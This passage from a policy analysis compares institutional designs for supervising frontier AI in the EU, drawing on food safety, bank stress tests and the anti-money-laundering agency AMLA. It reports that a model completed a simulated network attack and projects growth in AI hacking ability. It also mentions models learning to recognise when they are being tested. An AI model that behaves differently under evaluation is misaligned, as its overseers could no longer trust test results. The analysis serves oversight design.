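The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover an embarrassing finding about a European developer. The regulation does not mention publishing alerts.

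The panel has nevertheless had some influence. It contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November 2026, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and manipulation. The Commission's account mentions no alert, but the panel was less than six months old, so this is weak evidence of how it will use its power to issue alerts.

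A more basic limit is that an alert concerns one model, so the procedure is poorly suited to harm that many models cause together.

### Separating assessment from decisions

The best-known model for separating risk experts from rule-makers comes from food safety, and much of the theory behind it comes from the United States. In 1983 the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which distinguished estimating how much harm a danger could cause (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it after weighing costs, practical limits and public opinion (risk management).

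The council divided assessment into four steps, designed mainly for toxic chemicals. Scientists ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how many people are exposed, and what the overall risk is. For hacking, they would ask whether a model can break into networks, how much the damage grows as more attackers use it, which organisations are vulnerable, and how many break-ins to expect.

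The 1983 report rejected the idea of separate institutions, although it is often taken as an argument for them. It recommended that each agency keep the two activities clearly distinct, and warned that scientists in a separate body could lose touch with the questions regulators needed to answer.

European lawmakers went further after the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"). In Britain, one ministry was responsible for both farming and much of food safety. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. Then, in March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in humans. That disease has killed 178 people in the UK. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied but had been preoccupied with avoiding an alarmist reaction. The European Parliament criticised the Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health.

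In 2002 the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an agency with its own legal personality. EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the Commission and national governments decide what people may sell.

Having an independent agency assess large-scale risks can work well. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority reported that three widely used insecticides posed high risks to bees. The European Commission restricted them within months, even though national governments were divided. However, a ban on nearly all outdoor use took until 2018, so a clear assessment did not guarantee a quick decision.

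EFSA's independence from politicians did not make it independent of industry. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other EU agencies did not manage conflicts of interest adequately. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called the weedkiller glyphosate "probably carcinogenic", but EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies had asked somewhat different questions, and EFSA had also used company studies that outsiders could not read, so critics had no good way to check whether it was right. In 2019 an EU court ordered EFSA to release more of the evidence, and lawmakers then required it to publish the studies companies submit.

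An AI assessor would depend on company data at least as much. If it could not safely publish the evidence, it could let a second team of experts with security clearance examine the evidence and publish whether they agreed with its assessment.

Separate assessors also need clearly divided responsibilities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) amended EFSA's founding law as part of a wider reassignment of scientific work on chemicals among EU agencies. An AI assessor's work on hacking would similarly overlap with that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

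### Supervisors who test and then act

Financial supervisors usually both assess risks and decide what to do about them. In a stress test, they imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and can then make weak banks strengthen their finances. Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and would lose €4 billion in the scenario. If the supervisor wants it to have at least €5.5 billion left, the bank must raise €1.5 billion.

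In 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators stress-tested the 19 largest banking groups, published the results and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Many economists credit the tests with helping to restore confidence. The results mattered because the banks had to act on them, and because the government had promised capital to any that could not raise it privately.

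The European bank stress tests of 2011 went badly wrong. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably in July, but governments had to rescue it by October. The scenario assumed losses on government bonds that were too small, even though these bonds were the main worry in the eurozone at the time. A harsher scenario would have required officials to publicly consider that a eurozone government might default. National supervisors also did much of the testing, and their governments would have had to find money for banks that failed.

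An AI assessor could make the same mistake. If it worked for a government that had just put one company's model into every hospital, it might avoid assessing what would happen if that model became unavailable or turned out to be unsafe. Lawmakers could let outside experts choose at least one scenario each year, so that officials could not leave out every awkward one.

### A jump in hacking ability

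European institutions had to respond to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results within six days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the risks. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, whose article the newsletter summarises, recommended combining British expertise with the EU's legal powers.

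The European Commission responded with an action plan on 7 July 2026 (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). The Commission's *Factsheet* describes the plan as a structured response to the risks and opportunities of advanced AI for cybersecurity.

Testing took longer. Anthropic promised in early June to give ENISA access to a newer version, Mythos 5, but confirmation that ENISA was testing it came only on 10 September, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports. An American export ban explains some of the delay, but it ended in early July, and Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* gives no reason why access took another two months.

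The table compares three possible assessors, assuming that a similar model appears in 2030 and that the earlier estimate of 200 to 1,000 break-ins applies.

| | Assessor without powers | Agency that assesses and regulates | Commission department |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Publishes a warning with a range of estimates | Demands the developer's records and tests the model | Questions the developer and consults other departments |
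| What it can change | Nothing directly | The model's safeguards | Safeguards, funding for defenders and proposals for new laws |
| How it could fail | Developers withhold data or officials ignore it | It plays down a danger in a model it has already cleared | It softens a finding that would upset a trade partner |

An assessor without powers could be the quickest to speak publicly, because it would not have to prepare a legal case. It could explain that whether there are 200 or 1,000 break-ins depends mostly on how fast hospitals and companies repair their software. But without a legal right to data, it would have to guess the number of attackers. It might also exaggerate, because the harm from a false alarm would fall on others. If it warned of disaster five times and nothing happened, officials would probably ignore the sixth warning.

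A combined agency could act on its findings the same day, for example by ordering the developer to limit who can use the model. But its staff might look mainly for dangers they have the power to fix. In this example, repairing software cuts break-ins by 80%, and an AI regulator could not order every hospital in Europe to repair its software.

The Commission has the widest choice of responses, because it can fund repairs and propose laws as well as regulate the model. Its weakness is that it also wants cooperation from developers. In July 2026, the month of the cybersecurity plan, the AI Office published findings from experts it had consulted. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that they advised the EU to build its own frontier models and secure access to foreign ones. An office trying to secure access to an American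 model has a reason not to publish an alarming study of it.

The Commission does tolerate some public criticism from its own advisers. In November its scientific and ethics advisers used the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* to call for more European capacity to evaluate AI independently of its developers, as well as incident reporting and learning from near misses. Publishing such general advice is easier than naming a model that the Commission has failed to control.

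### Would a body admit that its own threshold was wrong?

The strongest reason to separate assessing risks from setting thresholds is that an assessor sometimes has to report that a threshold is in the wrong place. If the same body had set the threshold, it would be reporting its own mistake.

American banking offers a useful case. In 2019, following a law Congress passed the year before, the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules for many medium-sized banks. The change delayed Silicon Valley Bank's first supervisory stress test, and the bank collapsed in March 2023 before the test took place. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review that partly blamed its own looser rules and found that its supervisors had noticed problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

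An institution can therefore criticise its own threshold, and do so quite quickly. But the review came after the collapse, and the official who led it had joined the Federal Reserve three years after the rules changed, so he had less to lose from saying they were wrong.

In a milder example from the EU, the Commission's own research centre published Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the computation threshold. A regulator can discuss a threshold that is too low relatively easily, because raising it would please developers. Admitting that the threshold was too high would be much harder, since it would mean that the regulator's own decision had let dangerous models escape the strictest duties. A combined body is therefore most likely to be slow to admit the kind of error that matters most for safety.

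The Scientific Panel offers a partial remedy. Its alerts are partly meant to tell the AI Office about models that may warrant systemic-risk status, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, and these can include models below the threshold. But the Commission has reasons to hesitate to designate such models. Novelli and colleagues expect their developers to contest designation, possibly as far as the EU's top court. The Commission also doesn't have to review the threshold, however many models the panel flags. Lawmakers could require a review whenever the Commission designates three models below the threshold within a year.

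Testing and risk assessment fit well in one body, provided a second team checks some of the tests. Testers are often the first to notice a trend, such as several models learning to recognise tests, and assessors can tell testers which abilities matter most. Separate bodies for testing, assessment and setting the threshold would also compete for the same few specialists. Setting the threshold fits less well with the other two tasks, because it involves a political choice and assessors need to be free to criticise the threshold.

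If lawmakers gave one agency all three tasks, they could follow the 1983 advice and separate them internally. A chief scientist with a single fixed term could publish the risk assessment without the board's approval, and the board could then set the threshold in a separate document. This would be weaker than having two institutions, since the board would still control the scientists' budget, but outsiders could see where the board had departed from the science.

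Rule-makers should have to respond to risk assessments, whoever conducts them. EU law on genetically modified food already requires the Commission to explain why if its draft decision on a product differs from EFSA's opinion. A similar rule for AI would require the Commission to publish its reasons within, say, 30 days of closing a qualified alert, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

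## How large an agency would be and how long it would take to build

AMLA, the new anti-money-laundering authority, is the best guide to how an AI agency might grow. Bruegel modelled its proposed agency on AMLA, as did Zenner and Koomen.

The European Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2021, after a major money-laundering scandal, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026). The agency was established in June 2024 and started work in Frankfurt in July 2025. Under AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026), it should be ready to start directly supervising 40 financial groups by mid-2028. Lawmakers took about three years to agree on the agency, and building it is expected to take another four.

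| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 120 | 233 | 432 | 432 |
| Budget (€ million) | 13.6 | 43.1 | 66.9 | 96.0 |
| Part of the budget paid by fees (€ million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.2 |

AMLA has mostly kept to this schedule. It ended 2025 with 119 staff, according to its *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026). KPMG's *AMLA Single Programming Document* explains that in March 2026 AMLA began collecting data to adjust the risk models it will use to choose the 40 groups. It will make the choice in 2027. AMLA planned to finish four sets of technical standards for private companies in 2026 and has announced that three are final (AMLA, 2026).

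AMLA's hardest year for hiring will be 2027, when it has to add 199 people, after planning to add 113 in 2026. If it added only 113 again, it would enter 2028 with about 346 people, a fifth fewer than planned. AMLA takes five to six months on average to recruit someone from outside, and the Commission proposed cutting its 2025 budget by €600,000 because new staff were arriving more slowly than expected. An AI agency would probably find hiring harder, since it would compete with developers for people who can test frontier models.

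### Ten people for each company

Zenner and Koomen want their agency to have 450 to 500 staff. They apply AMLA's ratio of about ten staff per supervised group separately in four fields.

| Field | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Competition on the largest platforms | 7 | 70 |
| Safety on large platforms and search engines | 17–18 | 180 |
| General-purpose AI models and data | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | 7–8 | 80 |

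The staff column adds up to 470, but the agency would supervise only 20 to 24 different companies, because most fall under more than one field. At least five fall under all four, so each would have 40 staff assigned to it, or 200 in total. Some of this repetition makes sense, since an expert on app stores cannot test whether a model would help someone make a virus. But a good deal of the teams' work would overlap, such as learning how the company is organised and dealing with its lawyers. If the agency counted each company once, the same ratio of 10 staff per company would give 200 to 240 staff.

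The ratio is also too high as a measure of supervision. AMLA will have 432 people for 40 groups, but Bruegel expects only half of them to supervise those groups directly. *AMLA to deploy 200 supervisors for direct oversight, Szego says* (Boffa, 2026) reports that AMLA's chair, Bruna Szego, also puts the number at 200, or five for each group. Much of the remaining staff's work, such as writing rules for the whole financial sector and helping national units analyse suspicious payments, has no close equivalent in Zenner and Koomen's plan. At five people per company, 14 AI developers would need 70 supervisors, not 140.

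Even so, 140 may still not be too many, because supervising a developer differs from supervising a bank. Both jobs require officials to know one company well, read its internal records and question its staff. But a bank has millions of customers in several countries, and checking how it screens them takes more work the larger the bank is. National supervisors who already know the bank can share that work. A developer may have only a few important models, which are the same everywhere, but few countries have anyone who can test them.

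Much of the work on AI therefore depends on the number of dangers more than the number of companies. An agency needs biologists and hacking specialists even if it supervises a single developer. A better formula might be:

staff = specialists for each danger + staff for each company + central staff

An agency with 15 specialists for each of the four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance, five people for each of 12 developers, and 20 people for security, computing and legal work would also have 140 staff (60 + 60 + 20). These inputs are invented, but they show that the simple ratio would leave an agency overseeing few companies badly short of experts. With six developers, the ratio would give 60 staff and this formula would give 110. With 24, the ratio would give 240 and the formula 200.

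A staff of 140 is a reasonable starting point, since it is close to Pour Demain's separate figure of at least 160. An agency of that size would be more than three times as large as the AI Office's safety unit in mid-2026.

Zenner and Koomen expect their proposed agency to recruit only 100 to 150 of its staff from outside. About 350 more would move from the Commission's enforcement teams, but they note that this is the number of posts the Commission has planned, not the number it has filled. If the Commission had filled only 250 by the time of the move, the agency would have to recruit 200 to 250 people itself.

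### Converting an existing agency

Zenner and Koomen would save time by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending on health, digital technology, industry and space, into the AI agency. Other agencies would take over its programmes. They chose HaDEA partly because they doubt it will survive in its present form after the current EU budget ends in 2027, and because no group of governments has a strong interest in defending it. Its role has changed before. It began with health and food safety in 2005, and took on consumer and agricultural programmes in 2014 and digital ones in 2021.

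HaDEA already has offices in Brussels, a personnel department and its own accounts. AMLA had to set up all of these, and the Commission managed its budget until the end of 2025. Converting HaDEA would therefore spare the new agency some administrative work.

Building the agency from HaDEA would do little to speed up the slowest steps. The plan requires a founding law and amendments to the AI Act and several other digital laws, despite the promise of "no standalone legislative proposal" in the paper's summary. HaDEA's staff manage grants and contracts, so the agency would still need investigators and model testers. It would also have to decide how to run inspections and take over open cases, and AMLA is spending years preparing to do both.

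The case for acting soon rests largely on the EU's seven-year budget. Zenner and Koomen think a new body has a better chance if negotiators treat it as part of a wider reorganisation of spending. The next budget, for 2028 to 2034, amounts to almost €2 trillion and needs the agreement of every member state, according to Eunews (2025). The European Parliament set out its position in April 2026 in its *Interim report on the proposal for the multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026).

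Zenner and Koomen want the Commission to include the agency in its budget proposals, but the Commission had completed those proposals a year before their paper came out. Parliament or a government would now have to push for the agency during the budget negotiations.

But missing the window would be less serious than they suggest. The Commission proposed AMLA in 2021, when the 2021–2027 budget had already begun, and the EU still found the money. As a simple compromise, the EU could reserve funds in the next budget and spend them only if lawmakers later approved an agency.

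### Who would pay

AMLA's 2028 budget is about €222,000 per employee. At that rate, an agency of 470 people would cost roughly €104 million a year, and its 140 AI and data staff would account for €31 million of that. The real cost would be higher, because testing models takes far more computing power than checking a bank's records.

Companies will cover about 70% of AMLA's costs, but only from 2028. Until then, AMLA depends on public money, including about €108 million from the EU over three years and up to €20 million from Germany, its host country. The EU's share is tiny compared with an EU budget of almost €2 trillion, so governments that oppose a new agency probably object more to its powers than to its cost.

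Zenner and Koomen's agency could draw its initial funding from the fees that large platforms already pay. A Euronews report they cite put those fees at €58 million in 2025. AI developers pay no such fee yet. If 12 of them shared the €31 million equally, each would pay about €2.6 million a year, which would be negligible for Google but might be significant for a start-up.

Copying the platform fee would be a mistake because it is capped at a share of a company's net income. A developer that spent heavily and made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. AMLA's fees depend on a bank's size and risk, which would suit AI better. Lawmakers could base the fee on turnover and add an amount for each model that needed a full evaluation.

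### From a report to a working agency

Article 112 of the AI Act requires a review of the AI Office by August 2028, and assessments of whether an agency is needed by August 2029 and August 2031. Under the text on the European Commission's website, the Commission must publish the 2029 report and, "where appropriate", propose a change in the law. It must send the 2028 review to Parliament and the Council but does not have to publish it. Parliament should publish the review if the Commission does not, because a frank account of the office's weaknesses would help anyone preparing for the 2029 decision.

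The article does not require the Commission to wait until 2029 to propose an agency. The table compares a proposal in early 2027 with one that accompanies the 2029 report. At AMLA's pace, the law would take three years and building the agency would take four. The faster schedule assumes 18 months for the law and three years to build the agency, the shorter end of Bruegel's estimate for a platform agency.

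| | Proposed in early 2027 | Proposed in August 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force, at AMLA's pace | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Full supervision, at AMLA's pace | Early 2034 | Mid-2036 |
| Full supervision, on the faster schedule | Mid-2031 | Early 2034 |

The faster schedule is possible but optimistic. Parliament and the Council passed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, but that law adjusted an existing one and left the Commission with more power. A law that took power from the Commission and gave a new body authority over some of the world's richest companies would face much more opposition.

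### How far AI could move in the meantime

One projection continues the trend that Britain's AI Security Institute found, in which the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete doubled every five months. A more cautious one assumes that progress slows to half that speed, so the length doubles every ten months.

The faster schedule for building an agency takes 54 months. If today's models can do hacking work that would take a skilled person one day, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every five months, then by the end of that schedule they could do work that would take that person about eight years. If it doubles every ten months, they could do about two months of work. The eight-year figure is hard to take literally, because nobody has tests for tasks that long and the trend may not last. But even on the more cautious ten-month projection, models would handle tasks about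 40 times as long by the time the agency was ready.

One conclusion is that the agency would come too late. If the most dangerous years are the next four or five, the AI Office will have to deal with them, and a reorganisation would distract it. Its managers would spend time negotiating the transfer, and some testers would leave rather than wait to learn who would employ them. Losing five good testers from a team of 40 would do more harm than a new agency's independence could offset before 2031. Developers under investigation would also have a reason to delay if they expected another body to take over their cases.

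The same dates also support an argument for starting now. If AI keeps advancing, supervising it will matter even more in the 2030s, and each year of delay now means another year without an agency then. The EU proposed AMLA only after a scandal and then needed seven years to get it ready. If a disaster in 2030 persuaded everyone that the AI Office was too close to politicians, an agency built at the same speed would not be fully working until 2037.

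These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the early work on an agency mostly needs lawyers and budget officials, not model testers. The Commission could draft a founding law in 2027 without taking staff off evaluations. The serious disruption would come when staff and cases move, in 2030 or later if the agency were built at AMLA's pace. Lawmakers could still abandon the plan before then if the AI Office worked well. The best course is to start the legal work now and leave the testers where they are until the new body can receive them.

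AMLA also had help before it opened. In March 2024, three months before the agency existed, the Commission asked the European Banking Authority to start preparing rules on how banks check their customers. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) calls the result "a strong foundation" for AMLA's own version, which the agency finished that September. The AI Office could write down its testing methods and organise its case files so that another body could use them. This would be worthwhile even if no agency were created, because the office will lose staff and their replacements could use the same records.

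### Steps that need no new agency

Zenner and Koomen would begin with a forum in which the EU's data, platform, AI and cybersecurity bodies share information and agree on common guidance. They model it on a British forum whose work on quantum computing influenced recommendations for regulating that technology. The Commission would chair the EU forum without a vote, and it could open in 2027 if lawmakers quickly gave it a legal basis. The forum should help with problems that cross several laws, such as deepfakes. But Zenner and Koomen accept that it could not issue binding decisions or stop a commissioner from delaying a case.

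Protecting the AI Office inside the Commission would do more to limit political pressure, and some protections could be introduced quickly. The Commission could amend the decision that set up the office to give its head a single fixed term and allow dismissal only for serious misconduct. A later Commission could remove these protections just as quickly, so Parliament and the Council should eventually write them into the AI Act.

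It would also help if Parliament and the Council set aside a sum each year that the Commission could spend only on supervising models. The Commission could not move the money to a programme for start-ups halfway through the year, although lawmakers could still cut it in the next budget. At AMLA's average cost per person, €31 million would pay for the 140 people in Zenner and Koomen's estimate.

A right to publish may be the most valuable of these changes, and it costs almost nothing. The office's head could release an evaluation's main results and the office's recommendation 30 days after sending them to the commissioners, with the usual exceptions for trade secrets and security. If the rule began in 2027, two years of recommendations could be compared with the commissioners' decisions by August 2029. The report on whether the Union needs an agency could then include how often commissioners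 had overruled their own experts, and in whose favour.
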